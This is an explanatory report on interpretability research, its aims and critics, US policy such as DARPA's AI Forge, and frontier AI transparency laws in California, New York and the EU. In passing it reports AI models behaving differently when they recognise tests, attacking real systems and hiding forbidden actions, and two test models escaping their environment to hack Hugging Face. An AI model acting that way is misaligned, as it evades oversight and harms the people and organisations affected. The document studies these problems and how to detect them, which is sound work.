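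The example that most impressed the team came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% in tests before release, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then repeated the tests while subtracting the difference, called a steering vector, from the model's activity, and the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

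The 8% figure warrants some caution, because subtracting a vector can have side effects and Google DeepMind's researchers say a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer noticing the test. Still, the result was useful and did not require a full explanation of the model.

### What the two laboratories now want

Google DeepMind's team concluded that it should start from safety problems and choose whatever tools worked. It begins with a goal that would help with future, more powerful models, such as stopping them from behaving differently in tests. It then looks for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Doing well on the proxy task counts as success if the task does track the goal. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models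 that write "I should lie now", and then miss real deception.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to find it. In others, a team used its theory of a behaviour to predict which small change in the prompt would stop that behaviour.

The eight researchers say that they are proposing something broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter to them. They do not want to abolish the older programme, but they think it should also have to show results on tasks. Nanda had already become more pessimistic about it. In September 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him by reporting Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

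Anthropic's team moved in the same direction over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

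Anthropic's team now judges its work by whether it catches misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and whether it finds the cause when something goes wrong. This standard is less exact than a score on a proxy task. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, but it has added methods that describe a model at a higher level than its individual components.

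Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one such method, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). The autoencoder uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activity. But training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and the researchers used other methods to check their case studies.

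The results can be very useful, and the method is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it describes a model's internals. It is not mechanistic in the narrow sense, because the method itself doesn't identify the mechanism that produced the activity. In that respect it resembles the post-hoc explanations that Olah wanted to distinguish his work from.

### The case for full understanding

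Nanda describes the old hope as reverse engineering a model so completely that researchers could be sure there was no deception in it. Researchers who give up on full understanding lose the prospect of that certainty. A probe can find signs of deception that resemble its training examples, and a text description can suggest where to look, but neither can rule out a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. Partial tools may never be enough for a safety argument that has to show that something dangerous is absent from a model.

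*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay criticising Google DeepMind's approach, makes a different objection. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, so if both compete for the best score on a task, researchers will keep whichever methods win, even if they don't explain the model. The essay also criticises natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of the model's activity produced the explanation and the text may be invented. The objection has some force. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics before he had the theory, and a fundamental discovery about networks might fail every proxy task at first. But Google DeepMind's team spent much of a year on research without such tasks and says it learned little.

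The most hopeful argument for the original programme is that people misunderstood the evidence against it. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on the Circuits thread with Olah and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood directly, without a sparse autoencoder. He now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also thinks the Circuits thread's first article was mistaken about its only example of superposition in a circuit, a car feature that seemed to be spread across dog neurons, because no later part of the network uses the combination.

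When Cammarata retrained the model with a better architecture but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He thinks an apparently random mixture is usually a concept that has grown. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of the neurons' "poles" (each neuron has a positive and a negative one) had one main function. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

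His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical study of another open model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of the model's neurons each time it ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. These results are better than many researchers would have expected a few years ago, and the description test, unlike a reconstruction error, measures whether the descriptions predict anything.

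It is less clear that the approach will get easier as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so researchers have far more neurons to study in the largest model.

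*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), carried out during a fellowship at Anthropic, also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Full understanding and useful tools may therefore be less separate goals than they seemed.

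*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe, and a person could know what every neuron does without knowing how billions of them combine to plan a cyberattack. In Zachary Lipton's terms, such a network would be largely decomposable but far from simulatable.

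The argument now has commercial consequences too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Six aims under one name

Barez and colleagues sort the field into six "orientations". The examples of success in this table are illustrative.

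| Orientation | Aim | What success might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems, with proxy tasks as a guide | A model behaves the same in tests as in use |
| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely | Researchers can rule out a hidden goal |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Researchers see a new ability forming during training |
| Across time | Find what caused a behaviour | Researchers trace a bad habit to its training data |
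| Introspective | Get models to interpret themselves | A model's account of itself passes independent checks |
| Automated | Use automation to discover more | AI agents find a circuit and people confirm it |

One project can serve several of these aims. Goodfire's study, for example, used automation for an ambitious purpose. But success at one aim doesn't imply success at another. A team could trace a network's bad habit to its training data without knowing how the network carries it out. The aims also seem to attract different numbers of researchers. Around the time of Google DeepMind's change of course, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability, while Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated 100 to 200 for the older programme. Those proportions have probably changed now that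 Anthropic's team is moving as well.

### How the name fares on the three tests

The name has greatly helped researchers work together. It helped turn a few people's research programme into a field of hundreds within about five years, with its own workshops and tutorials, although some of that growth would have happened anyway because language models became so important. Researchers at rival companies write papers together, test one another's methods and argue about the same models. At first, the name did much less to encourage cooperation with the linguists, who might have saved the newcomers some trouble.

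The narrow technical sense is a good working definition because a claim about a mechanism can fail a causal test. The broad senses have no such test, and if any description of a model's internals counts as mechanistic, even a poor one qualifies. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, which would help if researchers adopted it. Methods can also clearly fail Google DeepMind's proxy tasks, but these tasks test whether a method is useful, regardless of whether it is called mechanistic.

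Researchers noticed the conflicts early and discussed them openly, which most of the field of explainable AI did not do. The third test is harder to pass outside the laboratories. Google DeepMind's team can treat the name as unimportant because its members know which task they are working on. A government that funds "mechanistic interpretability" in the hope of proving that models are safe lacks that knowledge, and may instead pay for a steering vector made from two prompts. It should ask which of the six aims a project has and what result would count as failure.

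## From Dario Amodei's essay to the US AI Action Plan

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more research on interpretability, mainly to find out whether powerful models were dangerous. Three months later the White House ordered a research programme on "AI interpretability" to make such models dependable enough for the armed forces to use, but did not specify which kind of interpretability it meant.

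### Amodei's case for hurrying

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but people can influence the order in which things happen, and they should learn to understand models before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Programmers decide what ordinary software does, but generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei borrowed from Chris Olah, so even their makers cannot say exactly why a model chose one word over another.

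He traced several problems to this ignorance. He compared asking a model whether it deceives people to asking suspects whether they are terrorists, which is about as reliable. He also wrote that because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, there was no solid evidence of deception in realistic settings, only theoretical arguments. He wrote this before models attacked real computer systems in 2026. Companies could find ways around a model's safeguards only by trial and error. Some lenders could not use the models because the law requires reasons for mortgage decisions, though this is a problem of explainability rather than interpretability.

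Amodei's long-term aim was an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, then treat them and scan again, as a doctor might before and after prescribing a drug. In a footnote, he cautions that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan results. The model might learn to pass the scan while keeping its faults, and the scan would no longer be an independent check.

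The results were promising but far from that aim. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3%. Its researchers had also traced a few circuits. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, one circuit activates "Texas" and another then activates "Austin". In an experiment closer to the proposed scan, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

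Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He urged other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into the research, and warned them that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it. He invited academics to join, especially neuroscientists, who would find artificial networks much easier to measure than brains. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed compulsory scans for now, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He also favoured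 controls on exporting chips to China. These controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that time to get interpretability to work. He did not ask governments to fund the research.

### What the White House wanted

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House proposed to fund interpretability research. It said that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It concluded that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake", as quoted by the military news site Breaking Defense. With breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, the country could use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains", according to a passage in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025).

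The plan recommended three actions:

1. DARPA would lead a technology development programme on the three subjects, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
2. The government would give the subjects priority in its forthcoming national plan for AI research.
3. The Department of Defense would work with the departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, among others, on "hackathons" in which outside experts would test AI systems.

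The two texts overlap, since Amodei also cared about national security and an unpredictable weapon is dangerous to its owner. But the same research result could meet the goals of one and not the other. Suppose a tool correctly predicts what a model will do in 98 of every 100 missions. An army might reasonably start using the model. Amodei would want to know about the other two missions, because a deceptive model could behave well nearly all the time. The texts also differ on speed. Amodei hoped to use some of America's lead to give researchers more time, whereas the White House put its passage in a chapter on accelerating innovation.

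The essay may have influenced the plan, but the government had already received the idea from other sources. The White House had invited public comments, and by March 2025 at least two academic groups had published submissions that mentioned interpretability. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, from a group of interpretability researchers, argued that the research would keep America dominant in AI and give people access to knowledge in models that humans lack. Stanford HAI cited interpretability as one reason to sustain federal funding for basic research.

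Commentators disagreed about whether the plan addressed interpretability. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. AEI's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed interpretability among the gaps in the plan. Perhaps AEI wanted a stronger federal role than a research programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposed such a role, recommending that agencies prioritise interpretable AI when buying systems, which would require a test for which systems qualify.

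### AI Forge

DARPA had already run a programme on "explainable" AI. It named the new programme AI Forge and held a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. The resulting report, *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the Action Plan's order and sets 15 challenges, five of them on interpretability.

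DARPA defines interpretability as research that helps people understand how AI systems behave, what they decide and what effects they have. That is much broader than Amodei's definition, which concerns the inner workings of AI systems. DARPA's first challenge, the closest to his definition, is to make testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. The second is to find out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, "without access to model internals". A team could meet the second challenge using only records of what the system did, which would help the armed forces but would not bring an MRI for AI any closer.

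The third challenge is to generate explanations automatically for different kinds of user. DARPA warns that this could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and wants continuous checks on them. The fourth is to trace why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions, and the fifth is to evaluate scientific work done by AI systems that surpass human experts. A reliable way to check an AI system's proof would be valuable, but it would not necessarily show how the system found the proof.

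DARPA's AI Forge programme offers modest funding. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces a letter from DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. DARPA expected to make several awards, and five at that cap would cost $7.5 million, shared among interpretability, control and robustness.

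DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities to its first call. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. Since an award runs for 12 months, finished results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

By November GovSignals was showing a new agenda for the second round. The agenda replaced the five interpretability challenges with two: predicting emerging failures early enough to act, and establishing their causes. It moved the evaluation of scientific work to a new area called AI assurance. (CAISI had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the government's new name for AI.) The narrower agenda is an improvement because researchers can count how many failures a tool predicts and how many false alarms it raises.

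### Anthropic's target for 2027

Anthropic has at most about a year left to meet its own goal. Its interpretability team has changed its priorities, but that doesn't mean the company has given up on the goal. The new priorities are arguably closer to it than the old ones, because a tool can detect a fault without explaining the rest of the model.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic is on course, because Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most". Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell when a tool has found most of them. Planting faults in a model would at least provide a known total. If outsiders planted 20 and Anthropic's tools found 15, the detection rate would be 75%, but only for the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant. The company would also have to count how often its tools reported faults in models that had none.

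### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

On 15 May 2025, between the essay and the plan, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the research Amodei favoured was a bad investment. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so this was a dispute among people who worry about dangerous AI.

They mainly argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while people can work only with short explanations. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model instead. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

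Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, which suggests the maps did not show what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of neurons that seemed to perform it, but those neurons did worse when researchers changed the task's format slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

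They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. Hendrycks helped to develop the method, so he has a stake in it. They also use Amodei's MRI comparison to argue against him. A real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so an "MRI for AI" might be the kind of high-level tool they recommend.

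The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but a much weaker one to looking for one specific thing. A developer who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test needs to answer only that question, not summarise terabytes. The point about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, since a single pattern that stands for "honesty" is a drastic simplification too.

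Later work answers some of their other points without addressing them directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that philosophers should help clarify the field's concepts and refine its methods, which implies that the field is worth repairing. Goodfire's 2026 experiments suggest that individual neurons are less confusing than Hendrycks and Hiscott believed. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since moved away from complete explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right about what the laboratories would find difficult. Their claim that the returns were "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in 2025, because interpretability tools had helped some of Anthropic's teams find a planted fault.

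### Could a policymaker have known?

An official who searched for the debate in June 2025 could have found it within an hour, but would have had no reason to search from the word "interpretability" alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott remarked that policymakers tended to assume interpretability would be a good thing. Amodei's essay would not have helped much. He mentioned academics' resistance to mechanistic interpretability in a footnote, where he called it bizarre and did not set out their objections.

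Even the critics' article could have misled a busy reader. The version on the AI Frontiers website opens by correctly reporting that Google DeepMind researchers had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which are one interpretability tool. In the newsletter edition, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that the company was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. An official deciding what to fund could have taken that as a leading laboratory's verdict on the field.

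DARPA's staff knew about many of the difficulties by 2026, since their report concedes that current methods do not scale. Intentionally or not, they also backed both sides of the dispute. The first interpretability challenge continues the search for internal mechanisms, while representation engineering and activation steering appear under AI control. Hendrycks and Hiscott, however, call representation engineering a form of interpretability. A total of federal spending on "interpretability" would therefore omit the approach that its best-known critics recommend.

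### What the word achieved in Washington

The word has been very effective at getting people to act together. Companies, universities, spy agencies and the armed forces helped to draw up or joined one programme, AI Forge, and people who want to keep AI under control welcomed it. The LessWrong users who posted Marge's letter called it a "crucial step" towards getting alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, into government and military use. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, had also praised the Action Plan's passage and asked for work on interactions between AI systems, which AI Forge now includes. DARPA might have funded similar research under another name, as it did in 2017, but it would have been harder to build this coalition around "mission reliability".

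Working definitions came late. The White House's order had no working definition, and DARPA's first was so broad that it covered almost any study of AI behaviour. The two challenges in the second round are more useful because they are much easier to fail.

People noticed some of the conflicts before much money depended on them. DARPA separated research that needs model internals from research that doesn't, and it warned about unfaithful explanations. The conflict over the purpose of the research remains, because DARPA wants evidence that lets decision-makers deploy AI "with justified confidence", while Amodei wanted a scan that might show a model to be unsafe. AI Forge could serve both purposes if each project stated in advance which findings would count against using a system.

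## Frontier AI transparency rules in California, New York and the EU

In September 2025, five months after Dario Amodei's essay called for compulsory disclosure of safety practices, California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. This disclosure law for the most powerful models covers risks, tests and accidents, but does not mention interpretability.

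New York and the EU have rules comparable to California's. In all three places, transparency mostly means a company tells the public or an official what it has tested and how it manages risks. Like the invented hospital that published its neural network, a company can disclose everything the rules require without anyone understanding how its model works.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the full text on the bill-tracking website GovBuddy. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

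Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model could do so, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. In these reports, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

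A company could satisfy the law without knowing why its model refused dangerous requests, or whether it would still refuse in a situation the testers did not think of. Suppose the company reports that its new model works in 40 languages and is meant for office work. It also reports that its biologists tested the model and found that it could not help someone make a weapon, and that an outside firm spent two weeks repeating some of the tests. With a contact address and a few other details, that report could be enough.

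The law does mention one part of a model's internals, the weights, which it accurately defines as numbers that help determine how inputs become outputs. It treats them only as something to protect. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and one kind of reportable incident involves unauthorised access to weights.

Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised summary.

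The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to publish a document, making a misleading statement and failing to follow the company's own framework, so a voluntary promise in a framework becomes enforceable. For example, a company that says it will search each model's internal activity for signs of deception breaks the law if it skips the search. This also gives cautious companies a reason to leave such promises out.

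A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings, a think tank, observed that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. Codifying these practices still has some value, because a company can no longer gain an advantage by quietly dropping them.

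### The hack that nobody had to report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no disclosure rule applied and that OpenAI itself revealed the incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold.

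The law's definitions help to explain this. They cover four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which a break-in at one company is unlikely to cause. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No public report on the two models was required either, because a developer must publish one only when it makes a model available to others.

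The fourth definition is also the part of SB 53 that comes closest to requiring interpretability. Developers must report deception only once they discover it, and looking inside the model might be the only way to discover deception that leaves no trace in its output. But the law does not require developers to look, so a company with better tools could report more incidents than a careless competitor.

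In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the company wanted developers to monitor such models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This would have covered the July hack, but developers would still do the monitoring themselves.

California has since gone further, though not yet in ways that bind developers. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. These reviews are voluntary (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post). The subsequent *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory reviews, auditors working inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On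 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Early in December Newsom was planning another order to let agencies implement new AI rules faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*).

### New York follows California

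New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

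New York's amended RAISE Act covers almost the same developers as SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists its main requirements as safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures. None of these depends on understanding a model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the final act has no whistleblower protections and drops an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits.

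Incident reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office there will administer the act and share enforcement with the state's attorney general. The department can write detailed rules, so it could require more informative reports than the statute does. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has passed a similar law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

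### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has had separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give usable information to companies that build on its model, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

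Most of this transparency is for officials and business customers rather than the public. The Commission's AI Office can request the technical documentation, but ordinary users cannot.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply. Most of the leading American developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Code uses "transparency" differently from California. Its transparency chapter covers the documentation of a model's basic properties, while the documents that most resemble California's "transparency" report and framework come under safety and security. Signatories send these documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that helps to deal with systemic risks.

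The Code also asks signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave, as the research organisation GovAI (2026) notes in its summary of a policy brief by Alan Chan. A company can write that its model should refuse to help with cyberattacks even if it does not know how the model identifies them.

European rules come slightly closer than California's to requiring information about model internals. An annex to the AI Act requires the technical documentation to cover the relevance of a model's different parameters, "as applicable". A neural network's parameters are mainly its weights, and no provider of a large language model could comply if the requirement applied to each of them. In practice, a provider can describe the architecture and state the number of parameters. The Code mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but signatories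 do not have to use it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Its maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

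| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers | All providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 calculations |
| Public documents | Safety framework and transparency report | Safety plan and transparency report | Summary of training data; some safety summaries under the Code |
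| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| In December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force and enforceable |

### Telling people that they face an AI

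Article 50 of the AI Act uses "transparency" in a different sense, to mean disclosing that a system or its output is artificial. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Most of these duties have applied since August 2026.

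Transparency under Article 50 differs from both the documentation of general-purpose models and the instructions that Article 13 requires for high-risk systems. A label reading "You are chatting with an AI" is completely transparent in the sense of Article 50, even though it gives no information about the model's training, risks or reasoning. The label doesn't need that information because its purpose is to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person. Interpretability research is neither necessary nor sufficient for a provider to meet this duty.

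### From model cards to system cards

Most of this disclosure now appears in documents that began as a voluntary practice. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses and performance, including how performance differs between groups of people. They wanted anyone considering using a model to learn its limits first.

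Many developers took up the form without giving that information. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, using data from October 2022. More than half of the site's models had no card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections the developers had filled in:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
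|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often described what they had done, and much less often how well the model worked or where it failed. The average model card had only 191 words. Few cards had a section on environmental impact, and even that number overstates developers' interest, because software had generated about 85% of those sections automatically. The figures are four years old and mostly concern small developers, so they do not describe today's leading companies, but they do show what can happen when a form is widely used and nobody checks the answers.

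Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. Better cards may therefore attract users, which would give developers a reason to write them. The experiment did not test whether anyone used the models more safely.

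System cards are longer than model cards and cover more than the model. A product such as a chatbot also includes filters, an interface and other software, and the combination can behave differently from its parts. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) therefore recommends documenting the whole system as well as each component. Developers of frontier models now report safety tests in system cards, and some cards include evidence from model internals. SB 53 accepts a system card or model card as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so one document can meet the legal requirement while also informing researchers and advertising the product.

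### Data cards as boundary objects

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, describe dataset summaries that they "designed as boundary objects" at Google. Over two years they worked with 12 teams to create 22 cards for datasets of images, text, sound and other material. Their template covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Each row gives more detail from left to right, so a lawyer can stop early and an engineer can keep reading.

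This resembles the standard forms at the Berkeley museum, which also collected the same facts from people with different skills. But people in the researchers' studies found documents meant to provide transparency "ironically, opaque" because the language was dense and assumed too much knowledge, a problem the museum's forms had largely avoided. When the researchers asked 30 experts at the company for examples of excellent documentation, the experts could not give any, though they quickly found bad ones.

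Pushkarna and colleagues responded by narrowing the readership of data cards. They distinguish the producers of a dataset from "agents", who decide how to use it or review it, and from "users" of the eventual product. Data cards are only for agents with access to technical expertise. Users need different explanations, which the researchers leave to other kinds of document. Data cards are therefore not intended for the public, on whose behalf legislators usually demand transparency.

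The researchers also found that teams had to agree on what transparency meant, who their audience was and what that audience needed before they could decide what to put in a card. Star's concept requires less consensus than that. A company can get a few teams to agree on these points, but a state legislature cannot bring together every reader of a system card to do the same.

### What the Transparency Index measures

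The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies.

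A score of 95 means that IBM discloses nearly everything on the list. The index is useful for comparing companies' openness, which is what it claims to measure. A high score does not show that a company's models are safer than others, that the company understands them well, or that anyone can trace how they reach an answer.

### The case for disclosure, and the missing reader

The main argument for disclosure laws is that governments do not yet know enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, argues that rules written too early may entrench bad practice, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. Under it, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies then check what the companies say. AEI likewise defends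 compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

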